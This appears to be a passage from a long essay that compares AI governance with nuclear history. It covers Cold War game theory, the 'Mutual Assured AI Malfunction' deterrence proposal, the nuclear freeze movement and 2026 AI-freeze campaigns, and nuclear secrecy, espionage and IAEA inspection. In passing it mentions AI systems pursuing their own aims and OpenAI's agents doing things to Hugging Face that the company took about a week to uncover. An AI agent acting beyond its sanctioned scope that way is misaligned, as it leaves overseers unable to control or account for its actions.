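*The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, by the columnist Andreas Kluth, illustrates what Hatz means by borrowed concepts. Kluth begins with Oppenheimer's 1953 image of the two superpowers as scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. He then goes through several games that theorists used to study the Cold War and asks which one fits the contest over AI.

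Suppose two countries can each race ahead or hold back. The games differ only in how each country ranks the four possible results. "Race alone" means one country races while the other holds back.

| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
| Chicken | Race alone | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Both race |
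| Stag Hunt | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a country does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. In Chicken, a country that is sure its rival will race should hold back, because the worst outcome for both is that both race. Each side therefore tries to look reckless. In a Stag Hunt, each country prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

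Kluth thinks Chicken describes AI better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does, and he would like the United States and China to play Stag Hunt. Which game they are in depends on what they believe about the danger. A government that thinks losing to its rival is the worst outcome is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it believes that a race would probably end in extinction, it is in Chicken. If it also believes that the result would be a disaster even if only it raced, it is in something like a Stag Hunt, and a reliable way to check on the other side would solve most of its problem. Arguments about a race with China therefore often depend on an unstated disagreement about how dangerous AI is, though the games don't settle whether to race.

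Kluth also recognizes a limit to these games. The scorpions and drivers all stand for people who control a technology. If AI systems pursue their own aims, there are more than two players, and the new ones may not share the human wish to avoid a crash. Cold War theory doesn't cover weapons that act on their own aims.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adapts nuclear deterrence theory to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They expect that any great power would act to stop a rival approaching superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, because the winner might dominate everyone else. A threatened country could spy on the project, sabotage it with covert cyberattacks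 and, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Since every government can foresee this, none should try to dominate the others. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in it.

The name comes from mutual assured destruction. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that when both sides have weapons that can survive a first strike, near-certain, devastating retaliation deters either from launching a large attack. The political scientist Sam Winter-Levy told the podcast 80,000 Hours that deterrence depends mainly on this "second-strike capability", the power to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Submarines provide it because an enemy cannot find them all. Nuclear deterrence also needs an unmistakable trigger, a punishment that no government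 could bear, and a believable willingness to inflict it.

Nuclear deterrence is stable because neither side can destroy the other's weapons in time to prevent retaliation, whereas MAIM is stable only while each side can destroy the other's AI project. A government that put its data centres underground, or spread the work over many sites, would weaken the threat, and it would have good reasons to do so even if it did not seek dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to leave their data centres, which hold their most valuable machines, exposed to attack, and advise building them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

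The trigger is also harder to see. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, although the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 show that it can be unclear whether missiles have been launched. AI improves by degrees, and no clear event marks the point when a project becomes a bid for dominance. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that counting chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. A government might then strike too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can tolerate considerable uncertainty and that a project of this size would be hard to hide from spies. Spies may well find the project, but it is less clear that they could judge how close it was to success, given that OpenAI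 took about a week to find out what its own agents had done to Hugging Face.

The sabotage threatened under MAIM is a much milder punishment than nuclear retaliation, because it would destroy equipment and delay work rather than destroy a country. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the threat would probably fail. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting supremacy might accept a few months' delay and start again behind better defences. Supporters of MAIM can answer that rivals could attack again, but the government would learn from each attack how to stop the next one.

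The weakest part of MAIM is the will to carry out the threat. Under MAIM, a country would have to strike a rival that has not attacked anyone, whereas nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that has already happened. The preventive attack on a weapons programme is therefore a better precedent than mutual assured destruction. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. Today the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either would have to think very hard before bombing the other's data centres.

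Cold War deterrence theory can also provide an argument against MAIM. Hatz describes a proposal by Seth Baum and colleagues in which rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully because each threatens to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure, such as data centres. If that threat is believable, it deters the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that countries would sabotage a threatening project whether or not anyone had a theory about it. This is plausible for covert cyberattacks. Around 2010 a computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, delaying the programme but not ending it. MAIM could similarly slow a reckless project, but it would probably fail against a nuclear-armed country that kept the hackers out and bet that its rival would not bomb it.

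## What the nuclear freeze movement achieved, and what AI campaigners take from it

In the early 1980s, millions of Americans called for a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop building new nuclear weapons. The freeze never happened, but in December 1987, five and a half years after the movement's largest rally, the two countries agreed to destroy an entire class of missiles. Some groups that want to halt AI development now cite the freeze campaign as their model, so it matters how much the campaign contributed to that agreement.

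### From a four-page call to a treaty

Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in 1980. *Freeze AI!*, an article in The Nation by the journalist Garrison Lovely, quotes her reasons for its design. She thought most people stayed away from campaigns against single weapons because those campaigns involved technical arguments and required only one side to give something up. A freeze was easy to explain and applied to both superpowers. She expected it to win "overwhelming popular support".

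Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, worked with other activists to put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts in November 1980. It won 59% of the vote, and many of the same towns voted for Ronald Reagan that day. Later freeze votes covered about a third of the American electorate. In the autumn of 1982, Arizona was the only state where voters rejected the freeze, although California passed it narrowly.

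Reagan's officials helped the campaign by describing nuclear war as survivable. One of them said the United States could recover from an all-out war in two to four years, and that everybody would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around". On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations special session on disarmament, about a million people marched to Central Park in New York in what was then the largest protest in American history.

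Retired admirals, trade unions and people who wanted to balance the budget joined peace activists in supporting the freeze. In *Freeze!* (2022), the historian Henry Maar concludes that religious groups were the most important backers of disarmament, and he calls the Catholic bishops the campaign's "moral backbone". In a pastoral letter issued in May 1983, the bishops accepted nuclear deterrence only as a step towards disarmament and called for a halt to new weapons. After that, Reagan could not easily describe the freeze as a far-left cause.

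The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the same month by 278 votes to 149, after narrowly rejecting one the previous August. The vote was largely symbolic. Members had added a condition that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow, and later in May the House voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate turned the proposal down that autumn.

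Nearly every Democratic candidate for president in 1984 endorsed a freeze, including the nominee, Walter Mondale. Reagan beat Mondale in 49 states. The result probably wasn't a verdict on the freeze, although it looked like one. Polls had found support of 70% or more for a bilateral freeze and Mondale won only 41% of the vote, so many people who liked the idea evidently voted for Reagan. But a proposal that had begun with support from both parties was now associated with the one that lost. Kehler came to regret the campaign's alliance with politicians who, he thought, had signed on only because they were unhappy with Reagan.

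Reagan had meanwhile changed his tone. In a radio address in April 1982 he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and told protesters, "I'm with you". In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the hopes that ordinary Americans and Russians shared. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow in March 1985 and met Reagan in Geneva that November.

At their second meeting, in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on Reagan's missile shield to the laboratory and Reagan refused. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted in The Nation, thinks they came "within a hair's breadth" of agreeing to begin abolition. That is generous, because their written proposals still differed over which weapons to abolish, and America's allies and generals would probably have resisted.

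In December 1987 the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of these missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, whereas a freeze would only have stopped them from adding more.

### Who deserves credit for the cuts

Reagan's officials took the freeze campaign more seriously in private than they admitted. His communications director described a widespread view that it was "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense policies". William Clark, the national security adviser, thought it might be the administration's most important national security challenge and opportunity, and wrote, "The fact that the activists have our attention should be kept secret." Reagan claimed that the campaign was a Soviet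 plot, although The Nation reports that neither the FBI nor the CIA found evidence of one. In his "evil empire" speech of March 1983, he asked evangelical Christians to oppose the freeze.

These documents show that the freeze worried the White House, but worried officials can improve their speeches without changing their policy. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf compared several periods of protest and argued that public pressure had changed policy by pushing American governments into arms talks. Reagan opened negotiations on long-range weapons at the end of June 1982, the month of the Central Park rally. In 1983 some members of Congress made their votes for the MX missile depend on a more flexible negotiating position.

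Maar goes further and concludes that public demand and antinuclear activism made the peace of the late 1980s possible. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives similar credit to peace movements around the world. The movement's influence is harder to show for the INF Treaty than for the opening of talks, because the American campaign had faded by the time Reagan signed the treaty.

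Other historians credit Reagan's own convictions. Paul Lettow argues in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) that Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and hoped his missile shield would make them obsolete. In October 1983, Reagan watched *The Day After* more than a month before ABC broadcast it. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed", and he resolved "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". Days later he told George Shultz, his secretary of state, that he might go to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and "propose eliminating all nuclear weapons".

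The diary is good evidence that the film moved Reagan and that his horror of nuclear war was sincere, but weaker evidence that it changed his policy, since he was already building up the deterrent he mentions. Even if it did, the freeze campaign could not claim much credit, because ABC had commissioned the film and its makers meant it to be apolitical. The campaign's link to the film was an activist who, according to The Nation, ran its publicity without the network's knowledge.

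People who credit Western military strength point to Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles there in response to the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads, while offering to negotiate. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, but Moscow refused. The American missiles began to arrive two years later despite huge protests in West Germany and Britain, and Soviet negotiators walked out. They came back in 1985, and the treaty of 1987 was close to Reagan's first offer.

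This sequence is awkward for supporters of the freeze, because if both countries had frozen their arsenals in 1982, the American missiles would never have arrived and the SS-20s would have stayed. But some of the officials who backed Reagan's offer expected Moscow to reject it, and Moscow accepted such terms only after a change of leader. European protesters had also called for zero missiles before Reagan did, so his offer may owe something to them.

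Gorbachev's decisions best fit the timing. Before the Reykjavik summit, he warned the Politburo that the Soviet Union was at the limit of its capabilities and would lose a new round of the arms race. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that a treaty on medium-range missiles wait for an agreement on the missile shield, and the INF Treaty was signed within ten months. Economic weakness can't be the whole explanation, because earlier Soviet leaders had kept building missiles while the economy stagnated. Gorbachev also listened to Soviet and Western scientists who opposed the arms race, as Matthew Evangelista showed in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). Campaigners may therefore have had some influence in Moscow, whatever they achieved in Washington.

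Nobody can rerun the 1980s without the freeze campaign or with a different Soviet leader, so this one case can't show how much each cause mattered. It does count against the simplest version of each explanation. The campaign was strongest in 1982 and 1983 but got no treaty, so public pressure was not enough by itself. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had limited their arsenals in 1972 without a comparable mass movement, so arms control doesn't always need one.

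The causes may also have worked at different stages. Protest may have helped bring Reagan into negotiations, the missiles in Europe gave him something to trade, and Gorbachev made the concessions that secured the agreement. There is fairly good evidence that the campaign affected Reagan's language and his readiness to open talks. It plausibly helped produce the INF Treaty, but that is much less certain, and nobody knows whether it averted a war.

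### Krauthammer's objection

The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who defended nuclear deterrence in *The New Republic* in 1982, called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Defenders of deterrence objected that a freeze would stop the United States and the Soviet Union from replacing old, vulnerable weapons with ones more likely to survive a first strike. A freeze would also have preserved the Soviet lead in medium-range missiles in Europe.

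Forsberg answered that the two superpowers were roughly equal overall and that a freeze would keep them so. Each already had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines, and needed no new ones to deter the other. Freeze supporters added that some of the planned weapons would make war more likely. The MX was accurate enough to threaten Soviet missiles in their silos, which could give a frightened Soviet leader a reason to fire first.

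It would be hard to call an idea empty when it had this much reasoning behind it, but its critics were right about Europe.

### The AI campaigns of 2026

Lovely adapted his article, published on 25 September 2026, from his book *Obsolete*, which came out a few days later. He compares AI specialists to the "nuclear priesthood" that dominated arms policy before the freeze campaign, and complains that they have mostly preferred technical proposals and private influence to mass politics. He argues that people can object to what AI companies are doing without understanding linear algebra, and that they need a clear demand and the will to fight for it. He also draws hope from Reykjavik, where two leaders discussed going much further than the campaigners had asked. This lesson depends heavily on Maar's view of who caused the cuts.

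The largest attempt so far to apply the freeze movement's model came from Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists launched in August 2026. Its web page for a protest on 20 October, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, said that experts had called a nuclear freeze naive, that a million people had filled Central Park, and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This account skips five years and leaves out Gorbachev. The page also said that people had "walked out in 1982", but the Central Park rally was on a Saturday.

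Activists rallied on 20 October in about 50 American cities and campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). About two dozen stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Dozens of students joined at one college north of New York City, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). These numbers are tiny beside the million in Central Park, but the comparison is a little unfair because that rally came 19 months after the first Massachusetts votes, whereas Irreplaceable was less than three months old.

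Turnout had been small earlier in the year too. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes Stop the AI Race, a march in San Francisco on 21 March, as the largest AI safety protest in American history. The march drew 200 people, and earlier protests had drawn about 25. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly men and nearly all white. The freeze campaign had the support of bishops and unions by the time it filled Central Park.

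On 30 November, Semafor reported a new campaign by a group "seeking to freeze AI development", again modelled on the nuclear freeze. Rothman (2026) responded the next day in the conservative magazine National Review with *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*. He called such campaigners the most dogmatic opponents of AI and recalled Krauthammer's verdict on the movement they admire.

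Only part of Krauthammer's objection applies to AI. Defenders of deterrence feared that a nuclear freeze would preserve a Soviet advantage, but American companies make most of the leading AI models, so a freeze that China also observed would preserve an American advantage. China might refuse for that reason. The objection that a freeze would have kept vulnerable missiles in service applies better, because a freeze on new models could similarly prevent developers from building safer ones. How much this matters depends on how much safety research people can do on existing models.

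### A demand people can vote on

Maxime Fournes, who leads the campaign group PauseAI, argues that a movement needs "one clear, concrete, defensible demand" and must keep it simple. Forsberg's demand met this standard because a voter in 1980 could picture what a freeze would stop, such as test explosions and new missiles in silos.

"Freeze AI" is just as short but much less definite. It could mean that companies stop training larger models, stop releasing them, or stop building data centres. On 20 October it meant different things in different places. An organiser in Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* wanted a statewide moratorium and rules for data centres. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reported that students in Tallahassee were mainly worried about surveillance. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House*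 (2026) reported that the president of the state teachers' association asked for "Schools, not screens". A legislature could act on all three concerns without slowing the training of frontier models.

Campaigns against data centres are the closest AI equivalent to the Massachusetts ballots, because people can vote on a building in their own town. Common Dreams' *Elevating Data Center Activism for the 2028 Election*, an opinion article by a supporter, reports that local opposition disrupted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first four months of 2026. By July the governor of New York had imposed a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres.

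These are real victories, and the freeze campaign had none like them in its first years. But a company that loses in one town can build in another, and Understanding AI warns that residents may lose interest once they have stopped the project near them. Their most common complaint is about water, which data centres use less of than people think. The voters of western Massachusetts stopped nothing in their own district, but they were asking for a change in national policy, as were voters in other states later.

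The nuclear freeze was also vaguer than it looked. A voter could support it without deciding how to check that the Soviet Union was complying, or what to do about aircraft that could carry both conventional and nuclear bombs. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the March protest, has likewise left open the details of a pause, which has helped him bring more people together. Somebody would have to settle those details before a legislature could pass a law.

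### Who would have to stop

Two governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, and the companies that built them could not sell them to anyone else. AI has several leading developers and millions of customers. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to experts, a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want the government to hold them all to the same rules. One law can bind every developer in a country, so the number of companies is less of an obstacle than it seems. Passing that law may be harder, because a cancelled missile disappointed its manufacturer and people in a few congressional districts, while a freeze on AI would disappoint investors throughout the economy and many people who use the technology at work.

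Forsberg made her proposed freeze bilateral partly to answer the charge that it would weaken the United States. AI campaigners have been less consistent about this, as the table shows.

| Campaign | Demand | Does it depend on others stopping? |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger strike at Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Stop releasing models | Yes, on every other company |
| Stop the AI Race, March 2026 | Pause AI development | Yes, on the other companies |
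| National walkout, October 2026 | Freeze AI until the public has more say and better protection | Not in its slogan |
| Hunger strike at Anthropic, November 2026 | Stop using AI to improve AI, and lobby for a treaty with one other country | Only the treaty does |

Four months after Trazzi and Denys Sheremet ended their hunger strike at Google DeepMind, a journalist asked the company's head, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined, and he answered, "I think so." This promise committed him to little, because he would have to keep it only if all his competitors agreed. But a similar condition helped make the nuclear freeze popular in the United States, because its supporters were asking their country to stop only if the Soviet Union did too.

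"Freeze AI Now" has no such condition, so opponents can reply that China would carry on. Some of the walkout's partners have proposals that would avoid this problem. Humans in Control (2026), a group that works with people of all parties, describes its main goal as a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Elliot Callender, the first hunger striker at Anthropic, also wants a treaty, but he wants the company to stop first and spend its money lobbying for one.

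Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* doubts that a treaty could work, because outsiders cannot see a company training a model inside a data centre. Verification was a problem for the nuclear freeze too, though satellites could photograph missile silos. A Semafor columnist was equally sceptical of "Plan A", a proposal to pause AI development for a couple of years with elaborate measures to prevent China from cheating. He compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

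Someone could have said the same of the INF Treaty in 1983, when Soviet negotiators were walking out. Lovely would take this as encouragement, but it should be only mild, because the talks succeeded after the Soviet Union got a leader willing to make large concessions. Ballots in Massachusetts could not have brought such a leader to power, and AI campaigners in San Francisco have no more influence over who governs China.

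### A danger people had seen

Lovely concedes that the freeze campaigners had an advantage because the nuclear danger was undeniable. Americans had seen photographs of Hiroshima and film of test explosions. Nobody has seen an AI system destroy a city, and campaigners who put extinction first have struggled with this.

Morgan (2026) follows one such group, Stop AI, in the online magazine UnHerd. Its members used to carry a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All". In late 2025 they elected a new leader, who wanted to talk about other harms as well because he had found that frightened people "just kind of shut down". Sam Kirchner, a co-founder, was apparently so unhappy about the change that he stormed out of a planning meeting.

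Extreme fear can also have worse effects than paralysis. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI and posted in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack.

Irreplaceable campaigns on harms that people already see, or think they see. It warns of lost jobs and higher electricity bills as well as a "doomsday machine", and promises a slowdown, a say in how AI develops and a stake in the economy. This should attract more supporters, but they may not want the same thing. The pacifists and retired admirals of 1982 disagreed about a great deal, but they all feared nuclear war. Some critics of AI companies, by contrast, think the talk of extinction is advertising for the industry. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who does fear extinction,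 went to a joint protest by PauseAI and a left-wing group in Britain in February 2026 and found most of the speeches "frankly dumb".

### Avoiding another 1984

AI campaigners may find Kehler's regret about the Democrats the hardest part of the freeze story to act on, although they have allies in both parties. In March 2026 the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed a declaration of principles on AI together with trade unions, progressive groups and religious organisations, as Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reported. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger limits on AI and has published an "America First AI Policy".

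The freeze campaigns lean further to the left. Irreplaceable's partners for the walkout included the Women's March, National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. When researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, at least 22 elected leaders responded within a day. Most were Democrats, and several may run for president, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders plans to reintroduce a bill in 2027 to suspend the development of advanced AI, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, citing Axios.

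This is beginning to resemble the Democratic field of 1984, and AI could become a party issue as the freeze did. 95.5 WSB's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) describes an effort to address voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 election. Democrats will also have more power than they had then. Republicans controlled the Senate when it rejected the freeze in 1983, but Democrats will take over Congress in 2027, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that they are pressing for action. If campaigners keep their distance from the Democrats to avoid Kehler's mistake, they might miss their best chance of a law.

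People outside political parties can also capture a movement. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a manifesto for PauseAI, one reader warned that skilled political operators tend to take control of the support a movement builds and use it for their own ends. His example was the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created it in 1887 to restrain the railway companies, but they may have used it to suppress competition. AI companies could likewise turn public fear into rules that only the largest can afford to follow.

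In April 1982, Reagan told the protesters that he was with them. He was trying to weaken their campaign by claiming to share its aim. But he kept saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and he and Gorbachev included that sentence in their joint statement in Geneva in 1985.

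## What the history of nuclear control suggests for AI rules

The treaty some AI campaigners want would need rules that rival governments could check. Scientists and governments have tried to control nuclear technology since before the first bomb. They began with secrecy, then tried a plan for international ownership, then inspections of civilian plants, and later treaties under which the superpowers counted each other's missiles. AI researchers have drawn lessons from all these efforts, but some of the lessons depend on features of nuclear technology that AI lacks.

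### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In 1933 Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron breaks up an atom, releasing more neutrons that break up more atoms. He told few people and patented the idea in 1934. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that Szilard transferred the application to the British Navy to keep it secret. A patent is an odd way to keep a secret, and Grace asked a historian of nuclear secrecy about this in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study of the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Szilard may also have wanted to alert the military, but the patent achieved neither aim.

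The idea became urgent in December 1938, when Otto Hahn discovered in Germany that a neutron could split uranium. Soon after the news became public in January, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently thought of a chain reaction, all within about a week. Szilard had planned to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. He eventually persuaded Fermi to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and on 22 April 1939 reported that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to sustain a reaction. A week later, German scientists and officials met in secret to discuss fission, and their war office started a project.

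Szilard did better in the United States. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his work on graphite as a material for slowing neutrons in a reactor, and he stopped another physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. German scientists had rejected graphite after testing impure samples, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. A paper by Fermi might have shown them their mistake. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

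Secrecy can delay a discovery if only a few people are close to making it and all of them cooperate. Szilard had few people to persuade, and he still failed to convince one of the most important. Secrecy would be much harder in AI, because thousands of researchers at competing companies work on similar systems, and some of those companies publish their models for anyone to download.

Withholding information can also reveal a secret. Soviet scientists realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report. It then removed a sentence from the second version about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product absorbs neutrons and stalls the reactor. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the omission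 that the problem was important.

One of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb could work, and Hiroshima revealed it to everyone. Here the comparison with AI holds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid most of the reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model with similar abilities. Its engineers still had to find a method, but they knew from o1 that one existed.

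### What the spies gave Moscow

The atomic bomb's designers worked in a guarded town in the New Mexico desert, where the Army read their letters, but Soviet spies still got the design. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's research, possibly before American scientists had seen it. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, later supplied detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the stolen material totaled 10,000 typewritten pages. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was a replica of the one dropped on Nagasaki, according to an essay in Fortune (2023).

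Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He expects AI developers to do no better, even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, so he warns them not to leave safety research until late.

The Soviet case also shows that a leak does not always remove a lead. A stolen idea helps a rival most when the rival already has everything else it needs. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by October 1945 but needed almost four more years to test one, because it still had to find uranium and build reactors. Historians often estimate that spying saved it only one or two years.

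The leading AI companies already have large data centres, so they could use a stolen technique quickly. Theft of a model would be worse, because the thief could run it at once, whereas Fuchs could give Moscow only information about the bomb. Ord's advice therefore applies at least as well to competing AI companies as it did to the wartime programmes. It applies less well to a country with few advanced chips, which could do little with what it stole.

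Ord considers the objection that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, and that its success depended on unusual conditions, since it was a wartime ally and many intellectuals sympathised with communism. Its recruiters rarely offered physicists money and found appeals to "the good of the world" more effective. Ord suggests that a commitment to openness in technology could similarly motivate leaks today. That is a guess, but an engineer who thinks no single company should control advanced AI would have much the same motive as some of the atomic spies.

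### The plan for international ownership

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, published a plan for international control. Advisers led by David Lilienthal had written it, and one of them, Oppenheimer, had shaped much of it. The advisers did not think inspection alone would work. If countries could legally run plants that made bomb material, inspectors would have to prove what each plant was for, and a government could throw them out and keep the material.

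The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could use safer reactors under licence. Any national plant capable of making bomb material would be illegal whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors who found one would not need to prove what the government intended. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its history of the plan that enforcement relied on transparency and cooperation, not immediate punishment, and that the whole plan depended on the United States and the Soviet Union working together.

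President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He had made the plan tougher by adding punishments for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

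Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy the bombs and then agree on controls. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July while the talks continued. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

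Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find it encouraging that governments in this episode seriously discussed an idea that would normally have seemed naive. Governments did so because the bomb was spectacular and the world order was in crisis. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn that such support can be "tenuous and cynical". In passages reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, they share the critics' worry that a future technology may not produce an event like Hiroshima that alerts governments in time.

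A RAND team led by Benjamin Boudreaux focuses on fairness. According to Hatz, the team concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that no country will accept AI rules that lock in a rival's lead. The team contrasts the plan with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

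A fairer plan than the Baruch Plan might also have failed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and any serious version of international control would have opened his country to foreign inspectors. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, but calls the power they would lose "largely symbolic". That power was real, because countries would have had to hand over their uranium mines to an international body. An equivalent body for AI would have to take over the largest data centres of some of the world's most valuable companies.

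The fairness argument depends on one side having a large lead. In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. American companies have a much smaller lead over Chinese ones in AI, so a freeze would lock in a smaller advantage. The RAND team's other condition is harder to meet, because the American and Chinese governments would both have to believe that unrestrained AI development threatens them too.

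The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that distrusts arms control, argues that China would gladly sign rules that slowed everyone down, because it is behind, and would then break them in secret while American courts enforced them in the United States. It cites Soviet behaviour during the Cold War as a precedent. The RAND team instead expects a country that is behind to refuse an unfair treaty. Fairer terms would address that refusal, but only good verification would address secret cheating.

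Soviet history partly supports the Institute. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. It also built an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites photographed. But most experts think it largely kept to the agreed limits on nuclear missiles, where each side could see much of what the other was doing.

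### How the nuclear inspectors work

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for less. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency for civilian nuclear technology in 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. The agency could inspect plants but did not own them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the IAEA its main task. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the agency check. In return, they would get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Almost every country joined. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs, and North Korea left and built them too.

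Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, so the company paid for a study of rules that could one day bind it. The process has four main steps:

1. Governments declare how much uranium and plutonium they have and where it is, and plant operators keep accounts of what comes in and goes out.
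2. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material by counting containers, weighing them, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories.
3. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material between visits.
4. If the figures do not match, the agency asks for an explanation, measures again or requests more access.

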